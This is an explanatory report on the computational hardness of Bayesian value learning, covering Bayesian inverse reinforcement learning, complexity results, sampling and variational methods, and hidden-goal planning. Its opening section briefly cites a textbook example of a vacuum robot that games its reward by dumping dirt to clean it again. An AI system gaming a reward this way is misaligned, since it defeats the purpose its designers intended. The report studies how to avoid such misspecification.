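# The computational limits of Bayesian value learning

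## What Bayesian value learning asks a machine to compute

Bayesian value learning is an approach to building AI systems that act on behalf of people without a complete statement of what those people want. The machine holds a probability distribution over what people might want, revises it by Bayes' rule as it observes what they do and say, and chooses actions that do well under the remaining uncertainty. Value learning in general means learning what people want from evidence; the Bayesian version also requires the machine to track its uncertainty.

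The motive for Bayesian value learning is that written objectives are often wrong in ways nobody notices until a machine pursues them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of that paper, has argued for this idea for years. In *AI*, a 2024 talk to safety researchers, he proposed machines that "know that they don't know what the objective is".

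All of this assumes that the machine can carry out the calculation, which many researchers have doubted. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) list reasons why so few people have tried to train assistants this way. The first is that deciding under uncertainty about the reward "is considered computationally intractable". They still trained such an assistant, for building houses in the video game Minecraft. The first learning algorithms proven efficient for a repeated version of the problem did not appear until July 2026, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026). These results conflict less with the claim of intractability than they seem to, because "the calculation" covers two different computations, and the size of each depends on how one writes the problem down.

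The formal work goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), which posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer what reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaced the single best guess with a probability distribution over rewards. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues asked how an assistant should act when it can see what a user does but not the user's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made the human a second player, who may deliberately teach the assistant.

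### The pieces of the problem

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time in which the decision-maker always knows the current state. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function R, which assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Solving the MDP means finding a policy, or rule for picking actions, with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Standard methods do this efficiently when the states are few enough to list in a table.

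Much of what follows uses the Q-value Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

In value learning, the human's reward function R(s, a; θ) is fixed by a parameter θ that the human knows and the machine does not. Each possible value of θ is a hypothesis about what the human wants, and the designer can make θ as simple or as elaborate as they like. In a toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ is a single number between 0 and 1 that weighs paperclips against staples. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming assistant, θ could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

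### From an action to a posterior

The machine begins with a prior, P(θ), its distribution over hypotheses before it has seen anything. It also needs a likelihood, P(a | s, θ): the probability that a person with reward parameter θ would take action a in state s. When the person acts, Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution after the evidence:

P(θ | s, a) = P(a | s, θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) P(θ′)

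The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis θ′ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The likelihood is a theory of human behaviour, and it has to allow for mistakes. If the machine assumed flawless people, a single slip would eliminate the true hypothesis for good. The most common choice is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q_θ(s, a))

Here Q_θ is the Q-value computed as if θ were the true reward parameter, and β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best action. In between, they are more likely to pick better actions, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

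This example is small enough to work by hand. A woman walks into a kitchen, and an assistant considers whether her goal is tea, coffee or soup. It is morning, when people in this house usually drink coffee, so the prior favours coffee. She can fill the kettle, grind beans or chop onions, and she fills the kettle. The Q-values below are invented, and β is 1.

| Goal | Prior | Q, fill kettle | Q, grind beans | Q, chop onions | Likelihood of filling kettle | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
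|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.787 | 0.157 | 0.39 |
| Coffee | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.422 | 0.211 | 0.53 |
| Soup | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.107 | 0.032 | 0.08 |

For tea, the likelihood is e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰), or 7.39 / 9.39, which is 0.787. The other rows work the same way. The products sum to about 0.40, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. Soup's probability falls close to zero. Tea has the highest likelihood and its probability nearly doubles, but coffee remains the most probable because its prior was much higher.

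How much the assistant learns depends on β. With β = 0, all three likelihoods equal one third and the assistant learns nothing. With β very large, the probabilities of tea and coffee end at 0.44 and 0.56, and the probability of soup falls to zero. No later evidence can then raise it, even if the person touched the kettle by accident.

The same formula applies well beyond the kitchen example. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat almost any human signal as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen listed. A demonstration is a choice among all the ways the person could have done the task. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the person could have left it running. They justify the formula as the distribution that assumes the least about a person whose choices, on average, come within some margin of the best available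 reward. Chatbot developers use a two-option version in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward function to people's preferences between pairs of outputs. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard RLHF methods use a single fixed value of β.

Boltzmann choice is still a crude account of people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it obeys the "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (the relative odds of two options never depend on what else is on offer) and that other plausible models of noisy choice exist. This property can distort the inference in the kitchen example. Suppose the sink has two identical taps, and the designer lists filling the kettle from each as a separate action. The posterior for tea after the person fills the kettle then falls from 0.39 to 0.33, although nothing about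 her has changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that Boltzmann choice describes someone who optimises imperfectly, and by itself does not model someone who is still learning what she likes.

### Inference and planning

The first of the two computations, which this report calls inference, is computing the posterior. Even three goals required nine Q-values, and in a real problem, filling in each row of such a table requires solving an MDP as if that row's goal were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir call this "an expensive operation". The normalising sum over all hypotheses is a separate difficulty.

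The second computation is planning, which means choosing what to do while θ is still uncertain and more evidence may come. Sometimes a machine with a good posterior need only average over it. One such case is when the human has finished acting and the machine will learn nothing more. For any fixed policy, expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so averaging the policy's value over the hypotheses gives the same number as scoring it once against the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir used this to show that the best policy is the optimal one for the mean reward function. Planning then means solving an ordinary MDP, with no extra computation to handle the uncertainty.

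The paperclip example illustrates the rule. The human can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose the human makes two staples. Under the policy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume for her, this means that θ is below one third, so a robot that started with a uniform prior now has a posterior mean of one sixth for θ. The robot makes 90 staples because their expected value is 75, compared with 50 for the even split.

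Averaging the reward functions fails when more evidence is on its way. In the kitchen example, suppose the assistant can fetch the tea tin, the coffee pot or the stock pot, with a reward of 1 for the right item and −1 for the wrong one. The coffee pot is the best choice, with an expected reward of about 0.05. But if the person's next move will show which item is right, and helping one turn later still earns a reward of 0.8, waiting is far better than fetching anything now. A machine that plans with the averaged reward function treats it as the single known reward function, so it assigns no value to information and counts waiting only as a delay. The reasons for wanting a machine to be uncertain are that it asks, watches and holds back, and these all depend on planning that takes future evidence into account.

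That kind of planning is modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state and must infer it. Here the unseen part is usually θ. The planner's current distribution over θ is its belief, b(θ). After each human action, the planner multiplies b(θ) by the likelihood and renormalises, as in the table. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) explain in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that treating the belief as the state turns the POMDP into an MDP in which the planner can see everything, but that this brings no computational advantage. This is because the beliefs over N goals fill a continuous space of N − 1 dimensions (a triangle when there are three goals), so no table can list them all.

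Looking ahead naively through possible conversations takes no less computation. If the assistant and the person each have ten actions, ten exchanges allow 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, histories. The planner must repeat inference at each one to update its belief.

Inference and planning can nonetheless differ in difficulty. If an assistant has an enormous hypothesis space but expects no further evidence, inference is hard, and planning is then an ordinary MDP. Planning can also be hard when inference is easy. Fern and colleagues proved that planning around a hidden goal is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and their proof uses cases in which the human's moves carry no useful information, so there is almost nothing to infer.

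### How large the input is

Whether this is efficient depends on what we measure the running time against. If the designer lists N hypotheses explicitly and already has the Q-values, an update takes one multiplication per hypothesis, a sum and a division. The work therefore grows in proportion to N, and a laptop can easily handle a million hypotheses.

Nobody will list human values one by one, so a more realistic description uses yes-or-no features, such as whether a person minds noise or wants leftovers kept. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each combination is a hypothesis. Twenty features give about a million hypotheses, forty give about a trillion, and a hundred give roughly 10³⁰. The computation for an update still grows linearly with the number of hypotheses, N, but it grows exponentially with n, the length of the description someone would actually write.

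Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that their algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of possible preferences and the number of actions on each side. This guarantee is useful for a problem with a few thousand possible preferences, but not for one with a hundred independent binary features, because a running time polynomial in 2¹⁰⁰ is still far too long to be practical.

If the prior treated the features as independent and every observation bore on just one of them, the machine could store n separate probabilities instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Human actions seldom bear on just one feature. Someone who leaves a party early may dislike noise or may want to sleep. If the machine sees her leave and then learns that she loves loud music, it should become more confident that she was tired. Seeing her leave has made the two features dependent, although the prior treated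 them as independent. With enough dependencies of this kind, the machine needs the full table of 2ⁿ probabilities again.

Earlier experiments with assistance games, the two-player version of the problem, had fewer than 20 possible goals. The Minecraft task has over 10⁴⁰⁰, because each goal is a complete house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. No computer can enumerate that many goals, so any assistant that handles the task must do something other than compute the sum in Bayes' rule.

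### What a hardness result means

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. Five of these classes come up in this subject.

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and it serves as the usual stand-in for "feasible".
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one may take a long search; Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a glance shows whether the pieces fit.
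- #P contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are, and it matters here because the denominator of Bayes' rule is a kind of weighted count over hypotheses.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time, including many about whether a player has a good reply to everything that might happen next.
- NEXP resembles NP, except that the proposed solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

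A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most of the separations between classes are conjectures. Nearly everyone believes that P is smaller than NP, but no one has proved it, or even the weaker claim that P is smaller than PSPACE. Of the classes listed here, only NEXP is known to be larger than P, so a NEXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

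The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. Until recently, many researchers assumed that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, which is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm beats exponential time but is far from polynomial, and it does not carry over to all of NP, because translating other problems into 3-SAT can add too many variables. NP-hardness is therefore still evidence that a problem is difficult. Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis no longer have that support, though some may still be true.

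Nearly all such results concern the worst case. If a planning problem is PSPACE-complete, no algorithm solves every instance exactly in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE. Many instances may still be easy, and a nearly optimal plan may be quick to find even when computing the optimal one is infeasible. Small problems can also be solved easily. The kitchen example takes a few lines of arithmetic, whatever class the general problem belongs to. It would be more informative to know how hard the typical case is, but that requires a distribution over cases, and nobody has a good account of what a typical problem of working out a person's wishes looks like.

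## Computing the posterior over reward functions

In the kitchen example, the Q-values were given, so each likelihood took one line of arithmetic. When a machine has to compute the Q-values for each hypothesis, this step takes up most of the computing time.

### One planning problem per hypothesis

The version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that Ramachandran and Amir introduced starts from an MDP with its reward function missing. The machine knows the N states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The unknown θ is a list of N numbers, one reward for each state. The evidence is a record of state-action pairs from an expert, who is assumed to be pursuing reward (and not, say, exploring) and to follow a policy that stays the same over time. Given θ, the observations are then independent, so the likelihood of the whole record is a product of Boltzmann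 probabilities:

P(record | θ) = P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(a₂ | s₂, θ) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, θ)

To find the posterior by brute force, the machine would go through these steps:

1. Pick a candidate θ.
2. Solve the MDP with θ as its reward function, which gives Q_θ(s, a) for every state and action.
3. Compute the Boltzmann probability of each observed action and multiply them together.
4. Multiply the result by the prior probability of θ.
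5. Repeat for every other candidate, then divide each result by the total.

Step 2 is a complete planning problem, and it sits inside a loop over all the candidates.

A small grid world shows how much computation this takes. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses a 6 × 6 grid with five actions (four moves and staying put), and all moves are deterministic. The learner is given the exact rewards for a path square (−1) and the goal (100), but only a range of −100 to 0 for each of water, mud and lava.

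Suppose the machine tries 100 values for each unknown, which makes a million candidates. Let γ be 0.9. Value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, starts from rough Q-values and repeatedly recomputes each one from the Q-values of the next state. One sweep updates 36 × 5 = 180 Q-values and takes about 540 arithmetic operations, three for each Q-value. Every sweep shrinks the error by at least a tenth, so 100 sweeps shrink it by a factor of more than 37,000. Those sweeps take about 54,000 operations for each candidate, and scoring 50 observed moves takes fewer than 1,000 more. Computing the posterior over all million candidates takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, nearly all of them spent solving MDPs. A processor that performs a billion operations a second would finish in about a minute.

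The computation takes a minute because there are only three unknowns. If all 36 squares had separate unknown rewards and the machine tried two values for each, there would be 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) candidates, and the same processor would need 43 days. With 100 values per square, there would be 10⁷² candidates. The time needed to solve each MDP grows only polynomially with the number of states, so the number of candidates is the larger obstacle.

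### Why the sum over hypotheses is hard

There might be a faster method than listing every candidate. The general results on this question concern Bayesian networks, which specify which variables depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each dependence. Value learning fits this form if the features of θ are hidden variables and each observed choice is a variable that depends on some of them. Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the values of others.

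Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a network can encode a logic problem, so a fast general inference method would also solve satisfiability quickly. Input size is measured by the total size of the probability tables, so the difficulty does not come from needlessly large tables.

The exact problem is also #P-hard, because it amounts to counting solutions. Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* shows that counting stays intractable in some restricted logical languages, including some where finding a single solution is easy.

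Approximation does not help in the worst case. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer within a fixed distance or a fixed factor of the true probability. The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* states that this holds for any absolute error below 0.5. A program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than that program unless P equals NP. Much the same limit applies to randomised algorithms. None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

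Whether this applies to a reward posterior depends on the posterior's form. Suppose θ records whether a woman likes each of n things, such as loud music, dancing and free food. Each weekend she chooses between staying at home, which is worth 0.5 to her, and going to a party that offers three of the things, which is worth one point for each that she likes. If β is large, she almost always takes the better option, so going to the party means that she likes at least one of the three. This condition has the same form as a clause in 3-SAT. Negated conditions come from parties that appeal to people who dislike something, as a quiet party appeals to people who dislike loud music. Finding a set of tastes that explains all her weekends is therefore equivalent to solving 3-SAT, and the denominator of Bayes' rule is in effect a count of the solutions.

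This example requires almost no planning, because each choice takes one step, and the reward is a simple sum. Inference is hard because the hypotheses are combinations of yes-or-no tastes, each choice involves several tastes, the same tastes recur in different choices, and her behaviour is reliable enough to rule combinations out. If every party offered only things that a person might like, one explanation would be easy to find, since a woman who likes everything would go to all of them. Computing the probability that she likes dancing would still require counting the combinations consistent with her choices, which Roth showed to be hard even for conditions of this restricted kind.

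### Whether approximation is a cure

*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, argues that approximation does not remove the intractability of Bayesian inference. It responds to cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian and say the brain doesn't need the exact posterior, as practitioners often say of value learning. Its example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation, the setting of all the hypotheses that is most probable given the evidence. In value learning, this would be the single most probable θ. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the maximum. The paper also cites a proof that it is NP-hard to find an explanation with probability of at least q, for any q strictly between 0 and 1.

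They accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well, but they explain this by a restriction on the inputs that makes the problem tractable. A modeller who claims tractability should therefore say what the restriction is. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (2019) later supported their narrower point about guarantees. It shows that several looser versions of the counting problem that people use in practice are not meaningfully easier to solve.

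The best-known useful restriction is on the shape of the network. Exact inference is tractable when no variable has too many possible values and the network has small treewidth, a measure of how far its dependencies are from forming a tree, as Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Suppose a person has 100 yes-or-no preferences that fall into ten groups of ten, so that what she does in the kitchen has nothing to do with her taste in music. If the prior also treats the groups as independent, the machine can keep ten tables of 1,024 probabilities instead of one table of about 10³⁰. The grid world has a different kind of structure, because its 36 squares share three unknown rewards.

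Restricting the problem to noisy choices can also make approximation easier. The hardness proof for approximation uses probabilities very close to zero. According to Huggins, Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, found an efficient randomised approximation for networks without such probabilities, in which no variable's probabilities change too much as the variables it depends on change. In the party example with β = 1, the probability of staying at home falls from 0.62 when the woman likes nothing on offer to 0.08 when she likes all three things, a ratio of about 8. With β = 20 the ratio is about 5 × 10²¹. So an erratic person can be easier to reason about than a reliable one, although each of her choices is less informative. Noise helps less as the record of choices grows, because the ratios multiply. Twenty independent observations that each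 favour one hypothesis by two to one together favour it by about a million to one.

Kwisthout and colleagues' argument therefore applies to value learning as much as to the brain. Practical methods may still succeed, but only because some property of the problem makes success possible. Nobody has established that human preferences divide into small separate groups. If they do not, good results on grid worlds are weak evidence of how well these methods would work with a realistic description of what people want.

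### Sampling rewards

Practical algorithms for Bayesian IRL are designed to be fast in common cases, but they offer no general guarantee. The oldest approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which the machine takes a random walk through the candidate reward functions and, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. To decide whether to take a step, the machine needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities. The denominator of Bayes' rule cancels, so the machine never has to compute it.

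Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, also reduces the computation needed for the inner planning problem. It moves between neighbouring points on a fine grid of reward vectors, keeping track of the optimal policy for the current point. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are linear in the rewards, so recomputing them after a small step takes little computation. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's action, the policy is no longer optimal, and a few rounds of policy iteration (a method that improves a policy step by step) are usually enough to make it optimal again. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the move. In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function.

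PolicyWalk is useful only if its random walk converges to the posterior in reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it gets within error ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps if the prior is uniform and no reward exceeds a constant times 1/N. They consider the limit on reward size harmless because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

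It does change the posterior, though. If β stays fixed, small rewards mean small differences between Q-values, so the model describes an expert who acts almost at random. With 36 states, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and rewards between −1/36 and 1/36, the best action in any state is at most 1.65 times as likely as the worst. With 1,000 states and rewards of at most 1/1,000, it is at most 1.02 times as likely. Demonstrations from such an expert carry very little information. Raising β in proportion to N would restore the information, but the bound in the proof would grow exponentially with N. The theorem does not cover informative demonstrations, though PolicyWalk may well mix quickly on them.

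### Sampling Q-values instead

Computing Q-values from rewards requires planning, but computing rewards from Q-values does not. Anyone who already has the optimal Q-values can read the reward off directly:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E averages over the possible next states. In the 6 × 6 grid this takes about 540 operations, as many as one sweep of value iteration, whereas solving the MDP took 100 sweeps.

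*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler that uses this asymmetry. The sampler proposes a set of Q-values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and uses the formula above to get the rewards it needs to evaluate the prior. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables from rewards to Q-values. Because the loop involves no planning, the sampler can also compute the slope of the posterior with little computation and use it to propose large moves that it will probably accept, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

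The ValueWalk paper compares ValueWalk's running time on three sizes of grid world with those of PolicyWalk and a version of PolicyWalk with HMC added. Successive samples in a random walk resemble each other, so the table gives seconds per effective sample, the time needed for the equivalent of one independent draw.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
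| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, and ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two posteriors on the smallest grid, where they were compared, so ValueWalk's speed does not seem to make it less accurate.

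ValueWalk also works with continuous states, which can't be listed in a table. In that case, it samples the parameters of a function that approximates the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a simulated spacecraft. It came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than a faster method needed, but training took between 2 and 19 hours. These problems are small by current standards; the lander, for example, has four actions and a state of only eight numbers.

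### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer chooses a convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves, and the machine adjusts the parameters until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. This is usually much faster than MCMC, but the approximation can be no more accurate than the closest member of the family.

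In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduced a method of this kind called AVRIL. They had concluded that sampling would not work outside small problems, because a sampler might need to train thousands of deep networks to plan, and training just one can take hours. AVRIL instead trains two networks together, and only once. The first takes a state and outputs a mean and a variance for its reward. The second outputs Q-values, which the method uses to score the expert's actions. A penalty keeps the two consistent by pushing the rewards implied by the Q-values towards values that are likely under the reward network's distribution.

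Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to intensive-care records, where the actions were whether to put a patient on a ventilator and whether to give antibiotics. AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions at least as accurately as the other methods they tested. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which is medically sensible. Hospital records contain no true reward function, so this experiment could not show whether the uncertainty estimates were right.

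There is good reason to doubt AVRIL's uncertainty estimates. AVRIL has a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-values, and the penalty ties the two together. Many other sets of Q-values could explain a short record of behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) compares AVRIL's output with samples from ValueWalk in a nine-state grid world. In five of the nine states, AVRIL gave the reward a standard deviation below 0.2, when the correct figure was between 40 and 64. The result also depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty, and lowering it to 0.1 gave roughly the prior.

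Their own method, QVIRL, applies variational inference to the Q-values. A network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with coordinates that determine how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so the data may constrain the differences between Q-values tightly but their overall level only weakly. The distribution over rewards follows from the formula that ValueWalk uses. The maximum of several normally distributed variables is not itself normally distributed, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution of approximately the same mean and variance.

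To test calibration, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8 × 8 grid worlds and gave each method five demonstrations of at most five steps. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90% of the time and ValueWalk's 89%, but AVRIL's only 52%. Bajgar and colleagues also scored the policies each method produced, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for optimal. ValueWalk scored 75 and QVIRL 71. AVRIL scored −22, so acting on its average reward was worse than acting at random.

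QVIRL was less accurate about unlikely possibilities. When each method was used to choose a policy that would do well in the worst tenth of cases, ValueWalk's policy scored 62 in those cases and QVIRL's scored 50. This gap is a concern for anyone who wants a cautious machine, because caution depends on accurate estimates of the worst cases.

QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations per Atari game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong method that doesn't estimate uncertainty. QVIRL learned to play well, but these scores are weak evidence about its posterior. No sampler can produce the true posterior for games like these, so QVIRL's intervals can't be checked against it. In continuous problems, the method also needs a hand-set weight to balance the prior against the data, which Bayes' rule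 would otherwise determine.

| Method | Problem | Input | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Three control tasks | Up to 8 numbers | 2–19 hours, mostly on one GPU |
| AVRIL | The same control tasks | Up to 8 numbers | 1–5 minutes |
| QVIRL | Grid worlds, spacecraft landing, highway driving | 64 states, or up to 25 numbers | 2–15 minutes on one processor core |
| QVIRL | Pong | 28,224 pixel values | About 90 minutes on one GPU |
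| QVIRL | Space Invaders | 28,224 pixel values | About 7 hours on one GPU |

The times were measured on different hardware, so only large differences are informative. Still, in five years Bayesian IRL went from inputs of eight numbers to video-game screens while continuing to estimate uncertainty over Q-values. Most of that progress came from removing the inner planning problem. Summing over hypotheses is as hard as before in the worst case, and variational methods avoid the sum by assuming that the posterior has a simple form.

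### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

There is another way to remove the inner planning problem, which is to ask people for a different kind of evidence. When a person acts, the likelihood of the action depends on its Q-value, and the Q-value depends on the best possible behaviour from then on. When a person watches two complete recordings and says which is better, everything relevant has already happened. The machine adds up the reward along each recording, R(A) and R(B), and computes:

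P(A preferred to B | θ) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

For two recordings of 20 steps each, this takes about 40 additions and two exponentials, whereas solving the grid world took 54,000 operations. Chan and van der Schaar credited Brown and Niekum (2019) with using comparisons this way for Bayesian IRL, and called it the only solution to the inner-loop problem before their own. They objected that the method needs people to supply the comparisons. That is a real obstacle with hospital records, but less of an obstacle for chatbot developers, who collect comparisons anyway.

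Comparisons can also make the posterior easier to sample. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that can take any value in a range. The log-likelihood above is then concave in the weights, so under a uniform prior the posterior has no separate peaks where a random walk could get stuck. The random-walk theorem that Ramachandran and Amir use then gives a polynomial bound without requiring tiny rewards. The log-likelihood of demonstrations is not concave in this way because an optimal Q-value is a maximum over policies, and the resulting posterior typically has several peaks.

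This advantage disappears when θ consists of yes-or-no features. The party example was NP-hard even though it involved only comparisons between two options and no planning. The advantage also disappears when a neural network computes the reward, because the likelihood is then no longer a concave function of the unknowns.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Even a machine with unlimited computing power would not always learn the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which a single policy makes sense under at least three quite different rewards, each with its high value in a different state. More demonstrations would not reveal which reward is the true one if the expert follows the same policy again.

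The Boltzmann model makes it possible to say how much remains unknown. Choose any number c(s) for each state and add it to all the Q-values in that state. The probability of every action stays exactly the same, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The reward function that goes with the new Q-values is:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)]

R and R′ therefore predict identical behaviour in every state. A 36-state, five-action world where each state-action pair has its own reward has 180 unknown rewards. An endless record of behaviour would fix 144 quantities, the four differences between Q-values in each state, and leave 36 degrees of freedom for which the machine must rely on its prior. The scale of the rewards is also undetermined unless β is known, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour the same.

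This ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine acts in the same environment, because R and R′ have the same optimal policy there, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose a man takes a ferry to an island every morning. He may enjoy the crossing or he may want to be on the island, and as long as the ferry is the only way across, some rewards of each kind predict the same behaviour. If a bridge opens, the first kind of reward favours the ferry and the second favours the bridge. An assistant that has watched him take the ferry for ten years has no evidence about which he will choose.

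Where more computation cannot help, the machine could gather more informative evidence by asking the man or seeing what he does when the ferry is cancelled. Bajgar and colleagues, who study how a machine should choose which demonstrations to request, allow it to change both how the environment works and where the demonstration starts, although their experiments varied only the starting square. The experiments also show that a poorly chosen request can waste the expert's time. Their grid included a "jail" square that nobody can leave, where every action has the same effect, so the expert chooses at random. An earlier method, which selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, selected only those starting in jail.

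## Planning when the human's goal is hidden

A machine with a perfect posterior over reward functions still has to decide what to do. If it will receive no more evidence, it can average the reward functions over the posterior and solve one ordinary MDP with that average, as Ramachandran and Amir showed.

Planning can stay easy even when the machine expects to learn more. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an assistant that learns nothing about the reward until the person states it in full. Suppose she does so with the same probability p at every step, whatever the assistant does. The best policy in the meantime is then the solution to an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and this reward:

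R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

E averages over the hypotheses, and V*(s) is the total reward the assistant could earn from state s onwards if it knew which hypothesis was true. The second term favours states from which the assistant could serve many different goals. Suppose a person is equally likely to ask for tea or coffee, which are kept at opposite ends of the kitchen. An assistant waiting beside the tea can earn 1 if she asks for tea and 0.2 if she asks for coffee, an average of 0.6. From the middle of the room it can earn 0.8 either way, so it should wait there. The assistant computes this by solving one MDP for each goal, which gives V*, and then one more with the altered reward.

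In this problem, the assistant's belief can only jump from the prior to certainty, and the assistant cannot influence when that happens. Ordinary evidence is harder to plan for because it comes in pieces. Each piece changes the assistant's belief, and its current action may affect what it sees next.

### The hidden-goal MDP

Fern and colleagues model this situation as a hidden-goal MDP. A person and an assistant take turns, and both can see the state. In each episode the person has one fixed goal g, drawn from a known prior over a finite set. Her policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability of each action in each state under each goal. This policy is part of the input and need not be good. Both the rewards and the transitions may depend on the goal. The assistant can act or do nothing. In one of their test problems the assistant opens doors for someone walking through a building, and in another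 it offers shortcuts to someone looking for a folder on a computer.

After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with π as the likelihood. This inference is trivial because the goals are listed and the assistant already has π, so it does not need to solve an MDP to find out how likely each action is. Any remaining difficulty comes from planning.

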